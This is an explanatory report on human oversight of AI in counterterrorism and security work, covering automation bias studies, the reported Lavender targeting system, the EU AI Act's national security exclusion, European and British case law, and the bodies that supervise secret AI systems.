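*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how people use AI advice in a military setting. The researchers surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each participant had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using features such as the shape of its tail. A supposed teammate, either an AI or a human analyst, then recommended an answer, and participants could change their own answer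 to match. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether they described the teammate as thoroughly tested.

People least familiar with AI had a 19% chance of switching their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 29% among people moderately familiar with AI and fell to 22% among the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it and that more knowledge corrects this.

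This is better evidence of how much people rely on AI than of whether they catch its mistakes. The main measure counted every switch, including those from a wrong answer to a right one. The task was also difficult. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, when guessing would have produced about 2.5. Participants who were more or less guessing had little reason to prefer their own answers to the software's.

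In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and distinguished switches to a right answer from switches to a wrong one. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. They focused on the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to work out the right answer. The survey group switched to a wrong answer in 9.0% of the trials with AI advice, compared with 3.9% for the cadets.

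These percentages are low partly because they include trials in which the AI was right. When the researchers looked only at wrong advice, and adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI, they estimated that the public followed it about 18% of the time and the cadets about 8%. Both groups therefore resisted most of the wrong advice, at least when they could see the evidence.

The cadets' training may explain why they did better, but the comparison cannot establish this. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets took it three years later, when AI tools were much more familiar. The researchers doubt that the delay matters much, and they do not claim to have identified the cause. The cadets were also students identifying aircraft for a little course credit, which is very different from deciding whether a stranger's messages show an intention to kill.

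The study's figure for algorithm aversion, the tendency to dismiss a machine's advice when it deserves trust, is less reliable. The researchers report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. But their total of 516 cadet trials is almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which the cadets received any AI advice (44% of 1,180). The total therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, so the cadet had no reason to change it. If so, 45% greatly overstates how often people rejected good advice.

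Rejecting a machine's advice can be disastrous. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

Research has found that people make more automation bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. This suggests that different counterterrorism systems produce different kinds of reviewer error. An analyst in a passenger unit sees mostly false flags and may get so used to rejecting them that they reject a correct one. An operator whose face recognition software is nearly always right is more likely to confirm the rare false match.

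Field data are harder to interpret because agencies usually record whether reviewers agreed with the software, but not who was right. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk of further domestic violence. The EDPS reports that an external audit found officers followed VioGén's recommendation in 95% of cases. Officers overrode it in the other 5%, so they could have caught at most half of its errors if it was wrong in 10% of cases, but all of them if it was wrong in 3%. The high agreement rate is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that officers approved the results without thinking.

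The same caution applies to Europe's passenger units. Their analysts rejected most flags, but nobody has shown that they rejected the right ones.

### When reviewers share the software's bias

A reviewer is unlikely to correct a bias they share. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, tested this with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment.

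The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as "applicants", who added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they decided how much of an investment to return to a lender. The researchers then trained models to predict how well applicants would do from their age, education, income and score on a short questionnaire. The "fair" AI used only this information, while the "generic" AI also used gender and nationality, and it favoured men and Germans.

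Each professional then chose between two applicants twelve times. One group had no AI, another had advice from the fair AI and a third had advice from the generic one. The researchers warned the third group that relying on the advice might lead them to discriminate. They still followed the generic AI as often as the second group followed the fair one, and their review did not prevent discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, because participants overrode it in favour of their own preferences. Germans tended to prefer German applicants, and Italians preferred Italian ones.

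Some of the professionals may have followed the discriminatory advice because they expected to earn more by doing so. The researchers paid them according to how well a chosen applicant had performed, and the generic models predicted performance somewhat more accurately than the fair ones (about 92% against 85%, though the team did not check this on separate test data). A security agency could create a similar incentive if it rewarded analysts for the number of suspects they found without counting the innocent people they wrongly flagged.

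In follow-up interviews, 13 volunteers generally put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The sample is too small to represent a profession, but the answers fit the Polish and Australian cases, in which staff did what their managers seemed to want.

Choosing between job applicants is quite different from assessing a terrorism flag, so the effect may not be the same size, but the basic problem probably remains, especially in politically sensitive cases. If officers already regard a protest movement or a religious minority as dangerous, and software trained on their past decisions flags its members, the flags will look right to each reviewer. The CJEU told passenger units to withhold discriminatory results, but an analyst who shares the prejudice may not recognise them.

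### Why a summary is harder to check than a match

Participants in the aircraft and hiring experiments could see what they were judging, and a person who reviews a face match can look at both photographs. But a person who reads a language model's summary cannot see what the model left out.

Suppose a model summarises 400 intercepted messages from a man police suspect of planning an attack. According to the summary, he asked his cousin for fifty kilograms of fertiliser and the loan of a van. If each statement links to the original message, the analyst can confirm both requests in a minute. But the model omitted a message in which the man complained about the poor soil in his vegetable garden. Every sentence in the summary is true, and nothing on the screen shows the analyst that anything is missing.

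To find the omission, she would have to read the messages that the agency used the model to avoid reading. Checking a sample would not help much. If she read 40 of the 400 messages at random, she would have a 10% chance of finding a particular one. Even if five messages cast doubt on the summary, she would have about a 41% chance of reading at least one of them.

An invented statement is easier to catch than a missing one. Horowitz and Kahn give the early example of language models that cited articles which did not exist. A reader who looks for such an article will discover the mistake. Psychologists call acting on wrong advice an error of commission, and failing to act because the system gave no alert an error of omission. Kahn and colleagues point out that their experiment measured only errors of commission. Their figures of 8% and 18% therefore do not measure how often an analyst would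 notice a missing message.

Summaries also contain judgements about meaning. "He threatened his brother" and "he joked with his brother" may describe the same message, and the analyst has to read the surrounding conversation to decide which description is accurate. If the model has also translated the messages, an analyst who doesn't know the language cannot check the summary without an interpreter.

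Better models make fewer serious omissions, but they may also make reviewers less watchful. The EDPS notes that people pay less attention when a system rarely fails. An analyst who has found 200 summaries to be accurate has good reason to trust the next one without spending an afternoon reading the original messages. Her trust may be sensible on average but still be wrong in the case of the man with the vegetable garden.

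How much checking a summary needs depends on what the agency does with it. An analyst who uses it to decide what to read first can correct it as she reads, although she may never reach the conversations at the bottom of the list. Before an arrest or a travel ban, somebody should read the original messages that support the case, along with the conversation around them. It would also be sensible to ask a model, in a separate request, for every message that suggests an innocent explanation. That might find the messages about the garden, though it could also fail if the model does not connect poor soil with fertiliser.

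### Lavender and the twenty-second review

The most extreme reported example of hurried review comes from the war in Gaza. On 3 April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 and Local Call published an investigation of Lavender, an AI system that the Israeli military reportedly used to identify people to kill. Six Israeli intelligence officers told +972 that Lavender had at one point listed as many as 37,000 Palestinian men as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. +972 also shared their accounts with the *Guardian* (Fortune, 2024).

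According to the passage that Longreads (2024) reproduced, the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt these lists, without requiring them to check thoroughly why the machine had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence. One source reported spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. The army reportedly knew that about 10% of Lavender's selections were errors, including some people with only a loose connection to a militant group.

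If that rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 men were on it by mistake. A precision of 90% is far better than that of passenger screening, but a false positive at an airport usually leads to questions or a search, while a false positive on this list could get a man and the people around him killed.

The reported check could hardly have reduced the error rate, because confirming that a target was male would have caught a woman on the list but not a man whom the software had wrongly linked to Hamas. More time would have helped only if the officer also had the raw intelligence and instructions to examine it. At 20 seconds each, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Spending ten minutes on the evidence for each man would have taken more than 6,000 hours.

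The Israeli military denied much of this. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law. Sania and colleagues treat this requirement as a symbolic safeguard that analysts bypassed, but they take that claim from the original investigation, so their paper does not independently confirm it. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably incorrect. They cite a later *Washington Post* article and say the use of Lavender instead reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept.

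The officers' accounts and the military's statement could both be partly true, since officers under pressure may skip checks that their directives require. Only the military's records could show how long the reviews took. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the problem was more a decision by superiors than automation bias among junior officers. A reviewer ordered to accept a one-in-ten error rate is following orders, not making a psychological mistake, so training about automation bias would not change the result.

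Israel also uses a system called the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other targets to a human analyst. Aviv Kohavi, who headed the Israeli military until 2023, said it generated 100 targets a day during the war of May 2021, compared with about 50 a year in Gaza before then. An agency that generates targets this much faster must either hire many more analysts or give them much less time to review each one.

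Police and border agencies work under different law from armed forces. International humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, allows armed forces to attack enemy fighters without first arresting or trying them. It forbids attacks on civilians and attacks that would cause civilian harm out of proportion to the expected military advantage. Police normally need grounds to suspect a particular person, and may kill only as a last resort. If police arrest the wrong person, a lawyer or a judge may still discover the mistake. Before a military strike, a targeting officer's review may be the last chance to catch a mistake, so a short review is much harder to justify, even though humanitarian law sets no minimum time.

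### What improves review, and what secrecy makes harder

Reviewers do better if they form their own opinion before they see the machine's output. The EDPS gives the example of radiologists, who can reduce automation bias by first interpreting a scan themselves. An analyst who receives only flagged passengers knows the software's result before she opens the file. An agency could hide the score and the reasons until she has recorded a view, or mix in some records that the software did not flag. This would take extra time, so it may make more sense for decisions with serious consequences than for every name match.

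Training helps more when it includes real failures. The EDPS cites research in which people who had seen a system make mistakes during training were less inclined to trust it blindly. This fits the West Point result, though it may not explain it. Experience alone is not enough to keep reviewers from being misled. In a 2023 study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI, and both experienced and inexperienced readers became significantly less accurate when the suggestions were wrong.

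The evidence is mixed on whether explaining a machine's recommendation helps a reviewer catch its mistakes. In an experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, a wrong recommendation did the most damage when it came with a simple explanation. Other researchers found that explanations reduced overreliance when the task was hard, the explanation was simple and participants had a reason to care about the answer. An explanation probably helps if it points the reviewer to something she can check, such as a passport number, and does harm if it only makes the recommendation sound convincing.

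Managers can change other conditions. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the Joint Research Centre's full report on the hiring and lending experiment, recommends guidelines on when to override the AI, a way for staff to justify doing so, and data for decision-makers on their own performance and biases. An agency could add a rule that nobody faces discipline for a careful, documented decision to reject the AI's warning, even if the person it flagged later commits an attack.

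This last rule would matter more in counterterrorism than in a laboratory. A participant who misidentifies an aircraft loses nothing, but an analyst who rejects a flag on a future attacker may face a public inquiry. An analyst who confirms a flag on an innocent traveller will probably never hear about the mistake. This difference should push analysts towards confirming doubtful flags, although passenger units have rejected most of theirs, perhaps because many are simple name mix-ups. The pressure to confirm is likely to be stronger where the evidence is ambiguous, as when an analyst has to judge what someone intends to do.

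Feedback is also much harder to give in secret work. Experimenters know which aircraft is hostile and can tell participants at once, whereas an intelligence analyst seldom hears about a threat she missed. Even if the agency watches someone, it may not learn for years whether that person is a threat. Data on an analyst's performance would then mainly show how often she agreed with the software or her colleagues.

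Secrecy also restricts the independent information that a reviewer needs most. Agencies share sensitive material only with staff who need it for their work, so the person reviewing a flag may not see the informant's report or the foreign intelligence behind a watchlist entry. She cannot call the suspect's employer about a suspicious journey without revealing the investigation. Even with plenty of time, good training and full authority to reject the flag, she may have only the data the software used to check its output against.

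## Which rules still apply when a government invokes national security?

The EU's AI Act does not cover national security, so its rules on human review do not bind agencies when they do national security work. A government that invokes national security therefore avoids much regulation, but data protection law, human rights treaties and national constitutions still limit what security agencies may do with AI. Some of these limits depend on how the agency got its data.

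### The exclusion in the AI Act

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies to any type of organisation, so it can cover a private contractor as well as an intelligence service. It is based on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state.

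Whether the national security exclusion applies depends on the purpose for which AI is used, not on the agency or the software. An intelligence service that used AI to sort job applications could not rely on the exclusion just because it is an intelligence service. A police force might be able to rely on it for work that really concerns national security.

The Act does not define national security, and EU case law makes it hard to separate from public security, which the Act does cover. *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Vogiatzoglou, 2024) reports that the CJEU has described both as protecting the basic interests of society and the working of the state. The Court distinguishes them by how serious and specific the threat is. A threat to national security is grave and present or foreseeable, whereas public security also covers the general, permanent risk of serious crime.

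The Court gives terrorism as an example of a threat to national security, but it is also a crime that police investigate every day under EU rules. A counterterrorism unit could therefore often describe the same investigation either way. The unit's software supplier would have more difficulty, because it would have to know at the time of sale whether future threats will be specific or general.

### One tool and two buyers

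Suppose a company sells software that combines travel records, phone records and social media posts, and scores how likely each person is to be preparing an attack. A police force buys it to investigate suspected offences. The Act lists this kind of profiling as high-risk, so the company will have to document and test the software, and the police will have to monitor it and assign trained people to review its output.

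The country's domestic intelligence service then buys the same software to look for unknown extremists. The Act does not cover the service's use, so the service has none of the duties that the police have as users. The company must still build the software to the Act's standards because it also sells it for policing. Recital 24, an official explanatory passage in the Act, confirms both points.

Vogiatzoglou expects suppliers with both types of customer to develop at least two systems, one that complies with the Act and one that does not. Recital 24 allows them to sell the compliant version to everyone, which would be cheaper, and Vogiatzoglou doubts that a separate version for intelligence services would be profitable. If suppliers sell only the compliant version, the services may get software that keeps good logs even if they did not ask for it, although the Act would not require anyone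 to read the logs.

The company could also build a version solely for the intelligence service, which would be outside the Act altogether. If the police later borrowed that version to investigate robberies, it would come under the Act, and the police would have to make sure it complied.

The case is harder if the service runs the software itself and passes one woman's name to the police, who stop her at an airport. The Act's duties for users fall on whoever uses a system under their own authority, and the police have only received a tip. They need their own legal grounds for the stop, but they may never learn that the tip came from a software score. Governments could keep a lot of AI outside the Act this way without misdescribing anything. Vogiatzoglou notes that intelligence services and police increasingly work together, so such cases are unlikely to be rare.

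### What the Act requires of the police

The Act's strictest rule for police, in Article 5, bans them from using live face recognition in public places except to find missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, locate suspects in listed serious crimes, or prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack. The threat of an attack must be genuine and either present or foreseeable.

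Police can use these exceptions only if their country has passed a law allowing it. They must assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system, and obtain prior authorisation from a judge or an independent authority whose decision binds them. In an emergency, they may start using the system first and apply for authorisation within 24 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and the results.

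Police may use the system only to confirm the identity of people they are specifically looking for. If they learned that a particular man planned to attack a Christmas market, a judge could let them search the crowd for his face that weekend. Scanning the same crowd for everyone on a national terrorism watchlist would be much harder to justify.

Article 5 contains other bans that matter in counterterrorism. It prohibits using AI to predict that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits, though AI may support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime. It also prohibits using AI to build face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting photographs from the internet or from cameras, or to deduce people's political opinions or religion from their physical features. These bans have applied since 2 February 2025, but an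 intelligence service acting exclusively for national security is exempt even from them.

Most other police and border uses are legal but high-risk. The Act's list includes profiling during investigations, assessing the reliability of evidence, and judging whether a traveller poses a security risk. Suppliers must manage risks, check their training data, make the system keep logs, and show that it is accurate enough. Police and border agencies must follow the instructions, keep the logs for at least six months, and assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. Searching recorded footage for a suspect's face is also high-risk and generally requires approval from a court or another authority within 48 hours.

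It is less clear whether the duties apply to the language model that summarised the intercepted messages of the man with the vegetable garden. A system on the high-risk list is exempt from them if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task, and a police force might argue that a summary only prepares for an analyst's work. The argument fails if the system profiles people, because profiling is always high-risk. A summary of one man's habits, contacts and intentions looks very much like a profile, but a supplier might disagree.

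### The delay to December 2027

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. It took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The regulation's stated reasons are that the technical standards and the national bodies that would check compliance were late. Under the Act's 2024 text, public authorities also have until August 2030 to make high-risk systems that were already in use comply.

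The delay does not affect the bans in Article 5, so police still need a judge's approval to use face recognition on a live crowd. But because of the delay, the Act does not require any approval until December 2027 for searching a recording of the same crowd.

Two smaller changes affect human review. The Act originally required organisations to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it sufficiently, but the new regulation only requires them to take measures that support this understanding. This is a loss, because training seems to matter a lot in the experiments on automation bias. The new regulation also allows agencies that use high-risk systems, and their suppliers, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This could be useful, because an agency that does not know its passengers' ethnicity can hardly check whether its criteria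 discriminate.

In the meantime, the EU's 2016 directive on police data protection still applies. It bans decisions made solely by automated processing that seriously affect a person, unless a law permits them and gives the person at least a right to human intervention. It also requires an impact assessment for high-risk processing. These rules cover much of what the AI Act will, but they concern the handling of personal data and do not require suppliers to test their software for accuracy.

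### When security work still falls under EU law

Governments have tried before to exempt national security from EU law, and in 2020 they largely lost in court. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, and other organisations had challenged French and Belgian laws that made phone and internet companies keep records of everyone's communications, including who contacted whom, when and from where. The French law also allowed intelligence services to make companies run algorithms on this traffic to look for signs of terrorism.

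The CJEU rejected several governments' argument that a national security purpose was enough to put a measure outside EU law. EU law applies if a state makes private companies process data in ways that EU law regulates. Only what the state does itself, without imposing duties on companies, falls outside it.

The Court then set conditions for the French algorithms. A government may order such automated analysis of everyone's traffic data only while it faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable, and only for as long as is strictly necessary. A court or an independent body must be able to review the order and make a binding decision. The criteria must be specific, reliable and non-discriminatory, and a person must re-examine each positive result individually before the authorities act against anyone. The Court later applied much the same conditions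 in its judgment on passenger data.

These conditions matter for AI whether or not the AI Act applies. If an intelligence service orders a phone company to scan its customers' traffic with a machine-learning model, the Court's conditions apply because the company has to do the scanning. EU law probably does not cover a service that collects radio signals with its own antennas and runs the same model on its own computers, even though a person whose messages were flagged could not tell which of the two had happened.

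Vogiatzoglou reads the ruling more broadly, to mean that EU data protection law covers an intelligence service's AI whenever a private company or the police originally collected the data. That would include most of the data worth analysing. But the ruling dealt with laws that compelled companies to act, and it is less clear that EU law still applies to the data once a service has lawfully obtained them.

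Vogiatzoglou also argues that Article 2(3) of the AI Act may conflict with the ruling, since it excludes national security work even when private companies do it. The clause closely resembles one that member states proposed for a privacy law in 2021, after they lost in court. However, the judges were interpreting an older privacy directive with different wording. They held that a security purpose does not automatically put a measure outside EU law, but that does not prevent EU lawmakers from excluding such a measure from a particular regulation. The exclusion from the AI Act's own duties will probably survive, but it cannot override EU data protection law where that law already applies.

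### The European Convention on Human Rights

The European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 states, including the United Kingdom and every member of the EU, has no general exclusion for national security. Article 8 protects private life. A state may interfere with it for national security, among other reasons, but the interference must have a basis in law and be "necessary in a democratic society". A state must therefore justify its surveillance, even if judges give it considerable latitude.

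In *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that states may intercept messages in bulk, but required safeguards including independent authorisation at the outset, supervision during the operation and independent review afterwards. The Court found the British system deficient partly because a minister, rather than an independent body, had approved the warrants, and because the applications did not describe the kinds of search terms that analysts would use. An AI model that picks out messages serves the same purpose as those search terms, so a court would probably ask similar questions about it.

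*Glukhin v Russia* (2023) concerned the use of face recognition in a politically sensitive case, though not one involving a terrorism charge. Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of him online, apparently used face recognition to identify him, and arrested him in the metro a few days later. The Court found that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and freedom of expression. It considered the use of such intrusive technology particularly hard to justify against a peaceful protester who endangered nobody.

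The Convention's weakness is that its court usually rules long after the event. The first applicants in *Big Brother Watch* complained in 2013 and received the final judgment in 2021, after Parliament had replaced the law they were challenging. Russia had left the Convention system before the Court ruled in Glukhin's favour. Neither judgment sets technical standards for AI, such as a maximum error rate.

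### Germany's ruling on police data analysis

The German Federal Constitutional Court has gone further in explaining why analysing data can be intrusive even when the police collected them lawfully. On 16 February 2023 it ruled on laws from two states, Hesse and Hamburg, that let police connect their databases and search them automatically to prevent crime. Since 2017, police in Hesse had used hessenDATA, a platform built on software from the American company Palantir. Hamburg had no such system in operation.

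The Court treated automated analysis as an interference with a person's rights, separate from the original collection of the data. A burglary victim's statement, a traffic accident report and a phone number from an old investigation each reveal little, but software that connects them may produce a fairly complete picture of a person's friends and movements, even if that person was only ever a witness.

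The severity of the interference depends on the data and the method. If a law lets police combine almost any data by almost any technique, as these two laws did, police may use that power only when there are specific signs of a danger to especially important interests, such as life or liberty. A legislature that wants a lower threshold must limit which data police may combine or what the software may do with them. Checking whether one suspect's car appears in two files needs much less justification than using a model to rank everyone in the files by dangerousness.

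The Court also warned that self-learning AI systems may move so far from their original programming that people can no longer follow how they reach a result, and that they may discriminate in ways that are hard to detect. It required special safeguards for these systems but did not ban them. It also noted that software from private companies or foreign states brings a risk of hidden manipulation or access to the data.

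The ruling voided Hamburg's provision immediately but let Hesse keep using its system under restrictions until no later than 30 September 2023. Hesse revised its law that summer and kept hessenDATA. Bavaria authorised similar analysis in 2024 and Baden-Württemberg in 2025, and the federal interior ministry drafted comparable powers for the federal police. By July 2025 the Society for Civil Rights, the association behind the original case, had filed further complaints against the laws of North Rhine-Westphalia, Bavaria and Hesse, including Hesse's revised version. Police data analysis therefore kept spreading after the ruling, but legislatures had to specify which data and methods they allow. The new complaints are about whether they have done so narrowly enough.

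### An AI treaty with a similar exclusion

The Council of Europe, the organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The treaty obliges the states that ratify it to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not cover national defence, and states do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests.

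Activities covered by the security exclusion must still respect international law, including human rights law. The treaty's explanatory report refers to the European Convention on Human Rights and the UN's International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Vogiatzoglou finds the exclusion hard to justify, given that the older convention has none. In practice, states keep the duties they already had but avoid the new treaty's more specific requirements, such as documenting AI systems well enough for affected people to challenge their use. A state can still choose to apply those requirements to its intelligence services, because the exclusion is optional.

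### The gaps in British law

The AI Act does not bind British agencies, and the UK has no general AI statute of its own. In its November 2026 report, Privacy International finds that exemptions in data protection, human rights and equality law can free the intelligence agencies from existing safeguards, and that the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the main law on surveillance, leaves serious gaps. The group concludes that the agencies use AI "with few guardrails or consequences".

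The criticism is strongest on equality law. British public bodies must consider how their policies affect people of different races, sexes and religions. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty because it had never checked whether its face recognition software was biased. The duty does not apply to MI5, MI6 or GCHQ, so nobody could bring the same claim if one of them used the same software without checking it. The Equality Act also permits discrimination that is proportionate and serves national security.

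The Data Protection Act 2018 gives the intelligence agencies their own data protection rules. These include some protection against purely automated decisions, but an agency may set aside much of the regime when national security requires it, and a certificate signed by a minister is conclusive evidence that it does. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 provides for police forces to follow the same rules when they process data jointly with an intelligence agency and a minister designates the arrangement. In the example of one tool and two buyers, the British police could therefore come under the intelligence service's rules.

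Invoking national security gives a government only a limited exemption from human rights law. The Human Rights Act 1998 binds the intelligence agencies like any other public authority, and people can bring claims against them in a special tribunal. National security can justify an interference with privacy, but the agency must still show that the interference was lawful and proportionate. Secrecy makes claims hard to bring in practice, because few people learn that an agency has analysed their data.

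The Investigatory Powers Act regulates in detail how agencies obtain, keep and examine data, and a judicial commissioner must approve most of the important warrants. However, it has no separate test for the software that examines the data. A commissioner can ask whether an agency needs a dataset, but the Act does not require anyone to show how often the model that searches it is wrong. Privacy International wants stronger safeguards and outright bans on some uses, particularly in automated decision-making.

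In 2023 the UK intelligence agencies asked for looser rules on bulk personal datasets, partly so that they could use the data to develop AI. Officials complained about how long authorisations took. Computing's *UK intelligence agencies lobbying the government to weaken surveillance laws for AI* reports that Ian Brown, a surveillance expert, replied that the disappointment of GCHQ's data scientists did not justify weaker protection of fundamental rights. Parliament nevertheless created a lighter procedure in 2024 for datasets in which people have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy.

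The agencies had a reasonable point about some of this material, since it seems odd to require a full warrant for a dataset that any company can download. But the German court's reasoning shows the danger of sorting datasets one at a time, because a model that combines ten individually harmless datasets may still reveal something private.

### The United Nations: a position paper and a stalled strategy

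Saul, the UN Special Rapporteur, launched a position paper on AI in New York in October 2025. As quoted by Just Security, the paper argues that earlier technologies have already "unleashed new waves of human rights violations" against journalists, opposition politicians and human rights defenders, and that there is good reason to expect the same from AI. It criticises the Security Council for urging states to adopt new technologies without enough regard for the risks, even in countries without independent courts. It also warns that AI mass surveillance can suppress dissent, according to Starling Lab (2026), a research group that contributed evidence.

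In the paper, Saul sees promise in European-style AI regulation as long as governments avoid excessive exceptions for national security, policing and borders. In his interview with Baroni, he called the AI Act "otherwise quite good" but said that it exempts some of the uses most dangerous for human rights. He recommends specific laws on AI in counterterrorism, effective human control and explainable systems. He also recommends that both companies and governments check for human rights risks from development to use.

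The prediction about AI rests partly on how states have used older tools, such as spyware, which is a sensible basis for caution but weaker evidence than documented cases of AI leading to wrongful arrests. The note for a March 2026 discussion of the paper, the United Nations' *Protecting Human Rights while Using Artificial Intelligence to Counter Terrorism* (2026), makes a similar point about the claimed benefits, stating that many systems are still in development and unproven in real conditions. GCHQ's director of legal affairs was on the panel, so at least one intelligence agency was prepared to discuss the criticism in public. Saul published another paper, on face recognition, on 19 June 2026, according to a notice from Nexa (2026).

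General Assembly resolutions carry more political weight than position papers, but neither binds governments. In 2024 the Assembly called on states not to use AI systems that cannot be operated in compliance with human rights law. Campaigners hoped to bring this principle into the ninth review of the UN's Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy in 2026. Staff of Privacy International and Statewatch proposed in Just Security that the new text require states to assess human rights risks before and during their use of such technology, and require UN bodies to apply the UN's due diligence policy when they help states acquire it.

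None of this got into the final text. After months of negotiation, the two countries leading the talks, Finland and Morocco, settled for a technical rollover of the 2023 text. The official count on 1 July was 140 votes to 3, with Japan abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Text Affirming UN Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy*. Japan's delegate later said the abstention was a technical error, which may explain why Saul counts 141 votes in favour. It was the first time since 2006 that the Assembly had not adopted the strategy or its review by consensus.

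The United States had asked for the vote, calling the text "bloated, outdated" and saying it "lacks focus". Saul concedes that shortening it was not unreasonable, since the 2023 resolution had grown to 28 pages from the original strategy's seven, but he objected to what the American draft removed. He also points out that no mechanism reviews whether states implement these resolutions, so even a much better text might have changed little.

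The rollover blocked both the wider powers in that draft and new safeguards for AI. The surviving 2023 language asks states to consider measures against terrorists' use of AI and, according to Just Security, already called for more use of AI and digital technology in counterterrorism.

### Should national security be excluded at all?

The legal argument for the EU's exclusion is that member states never gave the EU responsibility for their national security. That is a fair reason for the EU to leave the subject alone, but it doesn't apply to national parliaments. It also doesn't explain the exclusion in the Council of Europe's treaty, because states negotiated that treaty among themselves and could have applied it to any subject they chose.

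Governments have better practical arguments. Detailed documentation of an intelligence system could reveal which messages an agency can read, and a target who learned this would switch to another channel. An agency may also need to change its software within hours when an attack seems close, which is hard to do under rules that require testing and paperwork first. Most AI regulators also have no staff with the security clearance to inspect such a system.

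The AI Act's treatment of the police weakens the first two arguments. Police must register many high-risk systems, but in a section of the EU database that the public cannot see. In urgent cases they may put a system into service before getting the usual approval. If these procedures are good enough for a police unit hunting a terrorist cell, it is hard to see why an intelligence service hunting the same cell needs a complete exemption. The shortage of security-cleared inspectors is a real difficulty, but a government can solve it by assigning inspections to a body that already supervises its intelligence services.

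Critics also fear that governments will apply the exclusion too broadly. Vogiatzoglou points to the scandal over Pegasus, a spyware program, in which European governments cited national security to block outside scrutiny of their surveillance, and expects that some may try to classify border management as national security too. The European Commission and national authorities are supposed to prevent this, but interpretations of the exclusion may differ considerably between countries until a case reaches the CJEU.

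At the March 2026 discussion, Privacy International argued, contrary to the governments' position, that a counterterrorism purpose should bring stricter limits, because a mistake can deprive someone of their liberty. It also argued that an AI assessment should never be enough by itself to establish reasonable suspicion, and that governments should judge a new tool together with the surveillance they already have. In an earlier submission, it said that governments should not use AI in counterterrorism until they show they can comply with human rights law.

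The risks are a persuasive reason to have strict rules, but not necessarily to put them in the AI Act, which draws heavily on product safety law. A national statute written for intelligence services, with an inspector who has full access, might well control them better. The exclusion does the most harm in countries that have no such statute and whose general privacy law also exempts national security. A study of 14 African countries, cited in Just Security, found that national security exceptions limited the scope of data protection law in seven of them.

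## Which public bodies can supervise AI that is kept secret?

To supervise a secret AI system, a public body needs access to it, staff who understand it, and the power to change or stop it. Few bodies have all three. Data protection authorities can often order an agency to stop using a system, but many have little access to intelligence services. Watchdogs with access to an intelligence service's files can usually only make recommendations.

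### Six kinds of supervisor

The table shows the usual position of each kind of supervisor, though countries differ.

| Supervisor | Access to secrets | Technical skill | Timing | Power to stop a system | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges who give prior authorisation | Good, but mostly limited to what the agency puts in its application | Low without expert advisers | Before use and at renewal | Can refuse a warrant, but the warrant may not cover the software | High, though they usually hear only the agency's side |
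| Standing expert watchdogs | The broadest, with a few legal exceptions | Some, from a handful of specialists | Mostly during and after use | Usually limited to recommendations | Fairly high, but governments set their budgets |
| Data protection authorities | Good for police, often poor for intelligence services | Good on data, weaker on models | Before risky processing and after complaints | Can often order an agency to stop processing or delete data | High, by law in the EU |
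| AI market regulators | Under the EU's AI Act, police and border systems but not national security ones | Potentially the best, but many are new | Mostly once a system is on sale | Can take an unlawful system off the market | Varies, but high for police systems in the EU |
| Parliamentary committees | Some see secrets, but ministers may withhold them | Low | Usually after use | Can press for new laws, but cannot switch off a system | Independent of the agency, but party loyalties matter |
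| Ombudspersons | Often limited to the file behind a complaint | Low | After a complaint | Usually limited to recommendations | High if the government cannot easily dismiss them |

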